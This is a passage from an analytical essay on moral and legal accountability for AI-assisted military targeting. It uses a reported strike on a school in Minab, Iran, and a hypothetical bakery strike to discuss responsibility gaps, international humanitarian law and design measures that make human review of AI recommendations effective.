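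Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This may be true in the sense that Maven worked as its designers intended. Former officials told Newsweek that the systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people using them might be unable to keep up (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). But software that works as designed can still contribute to a mistake if its users misunderstand what it does. Palantir employees, some of them former senior officers, work inside Central Command's headquarters to keep Maven running, and they could have corrected the misunderstanding if they knew about it.

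All these sources have interests to protect. Palantir sells the software, and military officials may prefer an explanation that spreads the blame to a contractor's product. But the officials in Bloomberg's account also blamed the rush, the old intelligence and the staff cuts, which were the government's responsibility.

Anthropic's part is even less clear, because accounts of what its model Claude did inside Maven differ. Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents, while Military Times reported that it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). If the head of the company doesn't know, that limits what the company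 can learn from the strike. And even if a person made the final decision, Claude may have summarised the file they based it on.

### What the US government and the UN mission said

The officials in Bloomberg's investigation said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. President Trump suggested Iran had done it. On 9 March he said Iran might have Tomahawk missiles, without explaining how it could have got them. According to The Intercept (2026), the United States was the only party to the war using them. In June, Trump said "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, and in July he said he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

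Sarah Yager, Washington director at Human Rights Watch, said the strike could not be "boiled down to a blameless mistake". She argued that even if nobody meant to hit a school, the military had a duty to take all feasible precautions and clearly had not done so.

The most serious finding came on 17 September from the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of three experts who are not UN staff. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack when it struck the school. The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports complex in the city of Lamerd the same day, though Central Command denies carrying out that strike. The mission also accused Iran's government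 of crimes against humanity in its crackdown on protesters.

The UN mission concluded that US forces had acted recklessly in the Minab strike, directing the missiles at the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission's reasons included the failure to update the intelligence and to confirm that the building was a military objective.

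Awareness of the risk is harder to establish than the failure to verify. The officials in Bloomberg's account described staff who trusted an old record and expected software to correct it. These staff might have been careless without realising that they were taking a substantial risk of hitting a school. But commanders who order 1,000 strikes in a day, after removing most of the staff who look for civilians, could be expected to know that some of the targets would be wrong. The next section examines the legal tests for whether such general knowledge is enough for a crime.

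"Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* points out that the mission's report does not bind any state, although its evidence could be useful to international courts later. The White House dismissed the finding. Its spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, said that Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

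### What only the Pentagon's report could settle

The most important missing information is about the person who approved the strike. No public source gives that person's name or rank, describes the briefing they received, or reports how long they spent on this target. The briefing may have shown the date of the latest image, or only a line identifying the target as a Guard naval facility. Approving the strike after seeing a date of 2015 would be a different mistake from approving it without seeing a date.

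AI's exact role is also unclear. According to Bloomberg, the site was already labelled as a Guard facility when it entered Maven, and it came out among the recommended targets. An algorithm may have ranked it highly, staff may have chosen it with the software's help, or Maven may have mostly displayed a choice that planners had already made. Over-reliance could mean that one analyst skipped a search or that a whole department stopped doing searches.

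The UN mission reported that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not properly verified it. If so, planners may have given the school priority because of a recent report about one man, rather than treating it as just one old entry in a long list. Such a report would have given them a reason to look at the building again. The public accounts do not explain how this intelligence fits with the outdated classification.

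Whether anyone could have stopped the second missile depends partly on how long after the first it hit the school. The UN mission described the interval as brief, which would have left little or no time to call off the second missile. A photograph caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* put the reported strikes about 40 minutes apart, which might have given someone watching the first hit time to stop the second. The mission's account deserves more weight because it drew on satellite images, videos and analysis of the weapons.

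In March, Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead the full investigation, and said of the truth, "we'll share it when we have it". In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings that month. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months.

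In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon had still not announced its findings when Newsweek published O'Connor's article on 26 November, and no news of a release had appeared by early December. The House version of the annual defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would not start while the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing, as it did in October.

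## Who should answer, in morality and in law

Too little is public about the approval of the Minab strike to judge how much blame the person who approved it deserves. A hypothetical case avoids this problem.

An officer has two minutes to review each recommendation from an AI system. The system recommends bombing a building that it identifies as a militia's drone workshop. Vans come and go all day, and thermal images show something hot inside. The officer's screen shows a score of 91 and an estimate of no civilian deaths. The latest close-up photograph is 14 months old, but its date is in a "details" tab that she doesn't open. She approves the strike. The militia left a year ago, and a baker moved in. The heat came from the ovens, and the bomb kills nine people queuing for bread.

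### The responsibility gap

In 2004, Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, argued that some machines cause harm for which nobody can fairly answer. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the way people usually assign blame for accidents with ordinary objects. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, we blame the person who lit it. If it explodes, we blame the manufacturer. An operating manual transfers control to the user by describing what the device will do. Matthias thought this arrangement broke down for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory:

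1. People are fairly responsible only for what they could control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice.
2. A machine that learns during use comes to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user can predict.
3. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be fairly responsible.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons and added a moral premise about war:

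1. A war is fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers can't fairly answer for a weapon that chooses its own targets, because they did not control its choice and may have warned the buyer that it could go wrong.
3. The officer who sent it did not control its choice either.
4. The machine can't answer for anything, because punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer.
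5. Using such weapons is therefore wrong.

Sparrow accepted that some accidents in war leave nobody to blame, but he objected to weapons that would typically have this result. Critics of his third premise can reply that an officer who releases an unpredictable weapon has knowingly taken a risk, like one who fires artillery that may land off target. Sparrow agreed about simple weapons, but thought the comparison became unfair once the machine was really making the choice.

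Others object that wars fought by people already leave many deaths for which nobody is held accountable. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, accepts this but denies that the accountability gap is inevitable. It adds that nobody can cleanly compare human and machine warfare, since autonomous weapons operate alongside people and decision-support systems.

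Neither argument was mainly about a person who approves each strike. Sparrow thought human approval would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, although he expected armies to stop requiring it as combat became faster. But he also described a fighter pilot whose computer turns sensor data into icons marked "friend" or "foe". The pilot makes the final decision, but bases it on an earlier decision by the computer, which may be wrong.

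Matthias was more sceptical. One of his examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would close the gap, but a clinic with an expert would not need the software. He also thought people could not supervise a machine that had more information than they did or worked too fast for them to follow.

In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, Simpson imagines a ship whose defences must hit 1,000 incoming drones within five seconds, and which fire only while an operator holds down a button. The operator is in the loop, but Simpson doubts that she is responsible for each shot in a way that would justify blaming her for a mistake. An armed force that used her to avoid blame would be exploiting her.

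The officer in the bakery case had more control than that operator, because the target was a fixed building and a warning sign in its file was one click away. Officers cannot inspect the calculations inside a neural network, and to that extent Responsible Statecraft is right when it argues that those who approve AI-generated targets are ratifying recommendations "whose premises they cannot inspect". But nobody needs to understand those calculations to find out that a building is a bakery. Several people could have prevented the mistake by ordinary means, and it did not result from unpredictable behaviour that a machine had learned, so the case has no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense.

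### Shared responsibility and the moral crumple zone

Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. The same approach suits the bakery strike. An analyst left the file out of date, a commander set a pace of two minutes per target, a designer put the date in a tab, and a procurement official accepted that design. The officer approved the strike without looking further.

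Their shares of the blame need not add up to 100 per cent. If two people both leave a gate open when either could have closed it, each may be fully to blame for the dog's escape. A person can also contribute to a harm without deserving blame. For example, the designer may have originally put the date on the first screen and moved it because the army insisted.

Dividing responsibility in this way requires evidence about who did what. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, warn that decision-support systems may make it hard to trace how a recommendation was produced, especially since staff can use them at many stages. This is a practical problem rather than a gap in Matthias's sense, because someone may deserve blame even though investigators can't establish who.

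When it is unclear who is responsible for an accident, blame may fall on the person nearest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame for a system they had only limited control over, and the system keeps its good reputation.

Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged filter that started the accident, but had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times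 nevertheless blamed it "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline.

The operators did make serious mistakes, as Elish acknowledges. A person in a moral crumple zone may deserve some blame but receive far more than a fair share. In the bakery case, an army could truthfully announce that an officer had failed to check the date of a photograph, but leave out the two-minute limit and the design of the screen. The next officer would then work under the same conditions. In the bank studies described earlier, observers held a person more responsible when the colleague was an AI, which suggests that the public might readily accept the announcement.

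### When the display hid the harm

Ignorance excuses people only if they aren't to blame for being ignorant. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing about the patient's allergy has an excuse if the patient concealed it, but not if the doctor never asked. In the second case, philosophers call the doctor's ignorance culpable and trace the blame back to when the doctor could have asked.

How far the officer's ignorance excuses her therefore depends on what she could have seen, and at what cost:

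| What the system showed about the photograph | How far ignorance excuses the officer | Who else may deserve blame |
|---|---|---|
| A false date of yesterday | Almost completely | Whoever entered the date or failed to test the software that did |
| No date anywhere | Largely, unless she knew that old images were common | Whoever decided to leave dates out |
| The true date, in the "details" tab | Partly | Whoever set the pace and designed the first screen |
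| The true date, on the first screen | Very little, if she could have delayed the strike | Whoever discouraged delays |

A duty to ask has to be realistic. At two minutes each, the officer reviews 240 recommendations in an eight-hour shift. She has time to open every "details" tab for ten seconds, which takes 40 minutes in total, but a 20-minute call about each one to someone who knows the area would take 80 hours. She could use the dates to decide which targets need a call, and refuse or postpone any target she can't check in time. If her superiors would punish her for that, much of the blame moves to them.

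Excusing the officer doesn't automatically make the designer or anyone else guilty. The designer deserves blame if they could have foreseen that hurried reviewers would skip the tab, and the research on defaults and omissions described earlier makes this easy to foresee. A buyer who ran no trials with real officers, or ignored the results, is in a similar position. A buyer who asked for a simpler screen after officers had missed warnings on a cluttered one has a better defence.

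Suppose instead that the recommendation was accurate. The workshop is still there, nine people live above it, and the estimate of nine deaths is in the tab. The officer still had a duty to find out whom the strike would kill. Her excuse is weaker in this version, because anyone approving a bomb should ask about the likely harm to civilians, even if nothing on the screen raises a doubt.

Her excuse is even weaker if the first screen showed "collateral damage: 9". A member of the public might not think of nine dead people, but an officer learns in training what the term means. The euphemism may explain why the number made little impression on her, but it doesn't show that she lacked the information. Whoever chose the wording shares the blame for its effect on her.

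### What the law requires before an attack

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, imposes a duty to take precautions along with the rules of distinction and proportionality. The most detailed treaty text on these requirements is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts that customary law imposes versions of all three requirements.

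The rule of distinction allows attacks only on lawful military targets, and the bakery was not one. But lawyers generally judge an attack by what the people responsible reasonably believed at the time, so a reasonable mistake about the building would not normally breach this rule.

Whether the mistake was reasonable depends largely on precautions. Under the protocol, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. Opening a tab was feasible, and so was waiting for a new photograph, since the building could not move, so the strike probably breached this duty. Because the duty also binds planners, the commander who allowed two minutes per target can't treat verification as the officer's responsibility alone.

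The estimate of civilian deaths at the bakery was zero, so the strike passed the proportionality test on paper. In the version with an accurate estimate, someone had to weigh nine deaths against the value of the workshop. If the officer never saw that figure and nobody before her considered it, no one made that judgement. The attack could still have been lawful, even though nobody had considered whether it was, if a court concluded that a reasonable commander would have approved it.

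In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar (2026) argues that approving a machine-generated target is not the same as making these legal assessments. In her view, the software selects which features count as relevant and produces a ready-to-attack target, without the context the officer needs to judge it. She accepts systems that only display information and leave people to work out which objects are lawful targets. Her argument is strongest where reviewers see only a profile and a score, and weaker where they have the access and time to recover some of the context from the original images and reports.

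The law is unsettled on how far people may rely on AI for these assessments. Blanchard and Bruun note wide agreement that some reliance is permissible and that human agency must remain, but the debate about autonomous weapons has paid little attention to reliance on AI advice.

### Intent, recklessness and honest mistakes

A breach of humanitarian law is a war crime only if the person who committed it had a guilty state of mind, and the officer believed she was attacking a workshop. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) describes a form of responsibility gap in which a person who relies on an algorithm may lack the state of mind that the crime requires.

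The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets a high standard for criminal responsibility. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge, and that the court declined in the Katanga case to extend the article to people who foresee a possible harm and accept the risk. Other authorities have taken a broader view. Additional Protocol I covers attacks on civilians committed "wilfully". In the 2003 case of General Stanislav Galić, who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that this word includes recklessness but not negligence.

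The dispute matters for only some versions of the case:

| The officer's state of mind | Guilty under the Rome Statute? | Guilty if recklessness is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| She knew it was a bakery | Yes | Yes |
| She thought it might well be civilian and approved anyway | Probably not | Probably yes |
| She should have had doubts but had none | No | No |
| She had no reason for doubt | No | No |

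The officer who never opened the tab belongs in the third row, so she would not be a war criminal even under the broader standard. A military court could still punish her for neglecting her duty, if national law allows it.

Extending liability to recklessness may do less to close the responsibility gap than its supporters hope. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of research by the legal scholar Marta Bo, concludes that a lower standard of intent could still fail in most cases where people and machines work together, because the technology changes what people are aware of. Someone is reckless only if they recognise a risk, and automation bias makes people less likely to recognise it, so an officer who trusts the software completely is harder to convict than one who has doubts and approves its recommendation anyway.

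Recklessness was central to the UN mission's finding on Minab, so the finding fits the broader standard better than it fits the Rome Statute. The finding also raises the question of whether a commander's general knowledge that some targets will be wrong is enough for a crime. Suppose a commander orders 1,000 strikes and each target has an independent 99 per cent chance of being correctly identified. On average, ten will be wrong, and the chance of at least one mistake is above 99.99 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). But the crimes concern particular attacks, and the commander could truthfully say that the target of each one was very probably lawful.

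General knowledge of this kind is therefore poor evidence of intent to hit a school. It is better evidence of recklessness, which also depends on whether the risk was justified. A commander who skipped an easy check, knowing it would remove half of the errors, would have a much weaker defence than one who did every check that time allowed.

The law may also treat approving a strike differently from failing to stop one. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that a person can apparently commit a crime by doing nothing only if the crime is defined by its result, such as a death. The relevant crimes in Additional Protocol I require death or serious injury, while those in the Rome Statute concern conduct, such as directing an attack at civilians. If the bakery system had struck automatically unless the officer vetoed it, she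 might have been harder to prosecute at the ICC, even if she had known what the building was.

### Commanders, states and developers

Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can be guilty if they should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This is easier to prove than intent. But command responsibility requires an underlying crime, and the legal research project Rethinking SLIC points out that a robot can't commit one because it can't have a guilty mind. The officer's honest mistake in the bakery case creates the same difficulty, because if she committed no war crime, her commander can't be guilty of failing to prevent one.

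The commander could still be guilty because of his own orders. If he had read a report that a quarter of the images were more than a year old and then told staff to stop checking dates, prosecutors could examine what he knew and intended. Without such evidence, setting an unrealistic pace looks more like negligence, which may end his career but is not usually a war crime.

States are easier to hold responsible in principle. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, a state answers for everything its armed forces do and owes compensation, where appropriate, if they break the convention's rules on war. The modern law of state responsibility doesn't generally require proof that any individual had a guilty mind. The army's failure to verify the bakery would probably be enough to make the state responsible, whichever member of staff was at fault. But if everyone had taken all feasible precautions and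 still made a mistake, there might be no breach, and the families might have no right to compensation. Even if they have a good claim, they may find no court that can hear it, because states are usually immune from lawsuits in other countries and often restrict claims about combat in their own.

Developers are harder to hold to account. They usually work long before the strike, don't choose the target and don't intend to hit civilians. The ICC can try individuals but not companies, and suppliers can limit their duties by contract. Palantir denies responsibility for the intelligence behind the Minab strike. Matthias's point about operating manuals applies here, because a manual gives users control only if they understand what the machine will and won't do. If a supplier knows that users expect the software to perform a check that it doesn't, the supplier has a moral reason to correct them,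 whatever the contract requires.

Relatives of the people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis system on the Vincennes. A US appeals court rejected the case in 1992, holding that the law protected the government and the contractors from claims arising from combat. A developer could therefore avoid liability even for a product that a court would have found defective in peacetime.

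A legal review before the system enters service could find such a defect. Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, but Blanchard and Bruun report that it is unclear how far this requirement applies to decision-support systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that the requirement should cover those that influence how armed forces use weapons.

### Moving accountability upstream

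If an officer with two minutes can do little, it may be better to hold the people who designed her job accountable. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, makes this argument in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He imagines soldiers who have been warned of a threat involving a white van, when any white van they see could contain fighters or a family. A system designed to miss fewer threats will mistake more families for threats. Santoro argues that senior people should set the balance between these two errors in advance, under legal and political control, because a frightened soldier can't do it consistently.

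He would keep people involved during operations, but mainly to notice when the system as a whole is going wrong. Everyone in the chain would be accountable to a different degree. Engineers who ignored known faults and procurement officers who skipped proper checks would answer for more than those who followed sound procedures and carried out the checks. Military law already separates honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, so armed forces could extend these categories to the people who build and buy software.

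Simpson reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, partly through a move that experts at first took for a mistake. Simpson expects military software to propose plans that look equally strange. Because such a plan breaks the usual principles, a commander can't use them to judge it and can rely only on the system's general record. The people who authorised the system are supposed to test that record, so Simpson would place most of the responsibility on them. A commander who followed the system's guidance would receive neither blame for a bad result nor praise for a good one.

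This argument works better for surprising plans than for the bakery. It may be impossible to judge in advance whether an unusual manoeuvre will succeed, but someone can check whether a building contains ovens. A rule that excused commanders for following guidance would also remove one of their reasons to check. The people who approved the system would know its average error rate but nothing about this street.

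Critics can also reply that upstream accountability leaves nobody to answer for the individual strike. The designers can defend their error rate, the buyers can produce test results, and the general can point to a lawful policy. All of them may have acted reasonably even though the strike killed nine people. Simpson accepts this possibility. He thinks someone is always responsible, in the sense of having authorised or used the system, but sometimes nobody deserves blame. In earlier work on autonomous weapons, he argued that this is tolerable only if the weapons put civilians at less risk than an army without them would, and that risk is as low as technology allows.

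Responsibility can fall partly on the officer and partly on the people above her, because they controlled different things. She could open the tab, postpone the strike or report that two minutes was not enough. They could give her more time, move the date to the first screen and pay for newer photographs. Blaming her for the pace would make her a moral crumple zone, but excusing her for not opening the tab would treat her approval as meaningless. Holding people upstream accountable is difficult in practice, because those with the most influence over the system are also the hardest to prosecute or sue. Matthias later argued in The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means taking on powerful companies such as Google and Apple.

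### What the victims are owed

The baker's family would probably care about more than which official loses a job. Sparrow argues that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what their reasons were. Telling the family "We accepted an error rate of one per cent" would explain the policy, but not why this bakery was on the list. To explain that, someone would have to tell them about the old photograph, the ovens, the two-minute limit and the unopened tab.

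States also have legal duties after a strike. In a report on fully autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch (2015) points out that humanitarian law requires personal accountability for war crimes, and that human rights law gives victims a right to a remedy and obliges states to investigate and prosecute gross violations. An investigation matters even if it ends without a conviction, because it may be the only way for families to find out what happened.

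Compensation can be separate from blame. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, societies often share the cost through taxes and insurance. An armed force could similarly compensate the family of every civilian it kills by mistake, without requiring proof of negligence. It would then bear more of the cost of its errors, and families would not have to win a case against an army that holds all the evidence. But the force could also use payment as a cheap way to close a case without explaining the death.

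In 1996, almost eight years after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay about $62 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed on the airliner, without admitting legal liability.

Some losses outside war also cannot be compensated. Ji, writing about civilian uses of AI, argues that institutions should acknowledge and repair the alternatives people lost when an AI-guided decision failed. If an insurer wrongly refuses a treatment and the patient's illness becomes incurable, paying the original claim doesn't restore the chance of recovery. The insurer would owe the patient care for the illness as it now is and an honest account of how the refusal happened.

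## How to make human review do real work

Blame and compensation come after harm, but an armed force or an insurer can act beforehand by changing the conditions its reviewers work under, so that they have a realistic chance of stopping a bad recommendation. (The next section covers which laws and policies require such changes.) The changes worth making depend on what an approval is supposed to achieve.

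### What makes control meaningful

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the people and machines together respond to the morally relevant facts. If there are children at the target, for example, the people in charge find out and the attack stops. Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects.

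Suppose the officer in the bakery case had approved the strike in two seconds, long enough to read only a title and a score of 91. Both would have been the same if the militia had still been there, so her approval did not depend on whether the building contained drones or ovens, and it does not help meet the tracking condition. It does not help meet the tracing condition either, because she had no time to understand what the strike might do. A commander who knows the system's limits and accepts responsibility for using it could still meet the tracing condition, but the control would then be the commander's, and the officer's approval would not add to it.

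Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also described how everyone can fail the tracing condition without anyone misusing the system. The programmers know the machine's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. Something similar may have happened at Minab, where Palantir and some Central Command staff had different ideas of what Maven would check.

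Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system. For the individual reviewer, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions:

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | The problem with a two-second approval |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that would prevent the harm | The "reject" button works, but there is no time to request a new photograph or another plan |
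| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the risk and how to reduce it | The reviewer can read only a line or two |
| Self-control | The ability to decide on an action and carry it out | After hundreds of approvals, the click may be a habit |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk | A reviewer whose superiors count approvals has a reason to approve |

Oversight can be effective even when the person has to act quickly. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who hits a stop button milliseconds before a factory robot injures a worker. That person can see the danger and prevent the injury, whereas the officer in the bakery case can't see the danger in two seconds.

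On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for reducing the risk. A reviewer who lacks them is therefore a poor safeguard and the wrong person to blame if harm occurs.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Reviewers who see the software's answer first may stop looking for evidence. To prevent this, an analyst can first see the images and reports without the software's label, and record what a building is and whether to attack it. The software shows its answer only after that, and the analyst explains any change of mind. This mainly helps when the software's recommendation is wrong.

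Researchers call steps like this cognitive forcing functions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 199-person experiment, published by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, in which such steps reduced over-reliance but did not end it. Participants rated the most effective versions worst.

Newer results are mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of consumer reviews influenced people most when they came first, and often changed nothing once people had read the reviews. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases and three forcing steps failed to reduce bias. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which such steps may have made automation bias worse.

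The most relevant trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 70 US doctors to see an AI system's opinion either before or after giving their own. On difficult cases, doctors who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own scored 85 per cent and those who saw it afterwards scored 82 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group that saw it before scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

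This doesn't settle the question for targeting. The AI scored at least 87 per cent on its own, so relying on it usually helped, and the researchers did not plant wrong advice to test whether people would catch it. An armed force that wants reviewers to catch rare errors needs a different test. The added time was modest, at roughly a minute to a minute and a half on cases that took ten or eleven minutes.

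Everett and colleagues also found signs in the transcripts that the doctor's answer influenced the AI, even though they had told it to analyse each case independently before considering that answer. A targeting system should therefore finish its analysis before it receives the analyst's judgement. Otherwise the software may copy the analyst, and a commander could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

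Judging first is most useful when the reviewer has evidence to judge, such as a photograph of a truck. A commander who has only a summary of who is inside a building would be guessing, and might then defend the guess.

### What the first screen shows

A list that contains only ways to attack makes it harder to avoid an accurate but harmful strike. The second warehouse layout described earlier also offered a smaller bomb and the option to wait. Faas and colleagues conclude from their drone-overseer experiment that designers should give overseers a meaningful choice and a real possibility of preventing bad outcomes, although they did not test whether alternatives lead to less harmful decisions. Staff also need time to estimate the consequences of waiting, and a poor estimate could make waiting look safer than it is.

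Approving a recommendation should take about as much effort as rejecting or postponing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. If approving a strike takes one click but postponing it requires a form with five fields, reviewers will probably approve more strikes. Sterz and colleagues warn that a duty to explain can have the same effect, because reviewers who must file a report after overriding the system may avoid overriding it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for a written reason for agreement as well as disagreement. This removes the incentive to approve just to avoid writing an explanation, although it adds work to every approval.

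Stating expected deaths and injuries in plain words also helps when a recommendation is accurate but its harm is easy to miss. The sentence "This strike will probably kill about eight civilians and injure about 20" would appear beside the approve button, with a range if the estimate is uncertain. The evidence is indirect because the experiments on euphemism tested observers, not officers approving strikes. Some officers might find the work more distressing, or refuse strikes that would have saved lives. If the estimate is wrong, plain wording will make the wrong number clearer but won't correct it.

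Reviewers can catch wrong recommendations more easily if they see the source and age of the data. The first screen should show the date of the latest image, when someone last confirmed what the building is, and where each important fact came from. If two reports come from the same old database entry, the screen should count them as one source. It should also list the checks the software has not made. At Minab, a line such as "Maven has not checked this file for outdated information" would have corrected the belief that it had.

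A date and a link to the photograph are probably more useful to a reviewer than a paragraph of AI-written explanation. *AI Watchdog* reports that explanations can make people accept more wrong recommendations. In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

But warnings lose their value if they appear on nearly every target. *Who Does What?* notes that doctors suffer from alert fatigue, and officers could learn to ignore a red date too. A stricter rule would block approval of a strike on a fixed building until someone has obtained an image less than, say, 30 days old. This would take up surveillance time, and some targets will move before the image arrives.

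### Someone else who looks

A compulsory independent check requires a second person to establish what the target is, using sources not already used in the file. It addresses wrong recommendations, especially those that pass every stage because each stage relies on the same record.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, proposes a way to measure the independence of a check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares how often a fault gets past both the system that made it and the system that checks it with how often this would happen if they failed independently. For two human reviewers, the same idea gives:

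ratio = share of errors both miss ÷ (share one misses × share the other misses)

If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of errors and work independently, about 4 per cent of errors should get past both. If tests show that 12 per cent get past both, the ratio of observed to expected shared misses is 3, and the second review catches about half as many errors as it would if the reviewers were independent. Two reviewers who read the same outdated file could have a high ratio even if they never speak to each other.

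Independent checks need a lot of staff, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target. Commanders could reserve the checks for targets with old information or many people nearby, though a target may appear to have nobody nearby because its file is wrong.

A second reviewer can also be assigned to object. This person argues for refusing or delaying the strike, looks for civilians the file doesn't mention, and questions whether the target is worth the estimated deaths. The role can help with both wrong and harmful recommendations, and it makes dissent easier. The frigate captain who kept quiet about Flight 655 would have had less reason to defer to the Vincennes if his assignment had been to object.

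Another argument for assigning an objector is that one person's duties can conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must both choose the strongest candidates and prevent unfairness, and may neglect one duty for the other. An officer who has to produce targets and protect civilians faces a similar conflict. Assigning someone else to object reduces the conflict, but colleagues may learn to discount a person who objects to everything. The case for an assigned objector is based more on such reasoning and on accidents than on trials of targeting teams.

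### Time, training and rewards

A limit on approvals per hour gives reviewers time to carry out the other measures. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, one reviewer can complete 3 in an hour, and 20 reviewers can complete 480 in an eight-hour shift. A commander with 1,000 targets must then add reviewers, spread the strikes over more time or drop some targets. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found in an experiment that trained pathology experts relied significantly more on AI advice when their time was limited. The limit addresses both kinds of failure, since a hurried reviewer can overlook a photograph's age or a casualty estimate.

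Limits put a military at a disadvantage, and forces under attack would need an exception. A reviewer can also meet the limits without reviewing anything, by approving three strikes in a minute and then waiting 59 minutes. Amoroso and colleagues instead propose software that slows the process only at points that need high-stakes judgement and flags situations where people are likely to rely on it too much.

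Training should include cases in which the system is wrong. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who encounter system errors in training get better at spotting them later. Amoroso and colleagues want training to teach "reflective skepticism" as well as how to operate the system. Training should also cover accurate recommendations, for example by having officers explain who would die in a strike before deciding whether to approve it. The West Point cadets' better results are encouraging, but the comparison can't show that training caused them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review in which neither training nor instructions had prevented automation bias.

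Gan and Gan are mainly concerned with skills that people lose because the software works well. They cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of procedures before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Differences in patients or effort could explain part of the drop.

In their mathematical model, an organisation with an excellent automated checker detects 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, but it stops paying for staff to practise. When the checker first fails, its staff detect only 21.5 per cent. An organisation with a weaker checker keeps practising and detects 75 per cent in the same situation. These figures come from a simulation with chosen inputs, so they illustrate a risk but don't predict its size.

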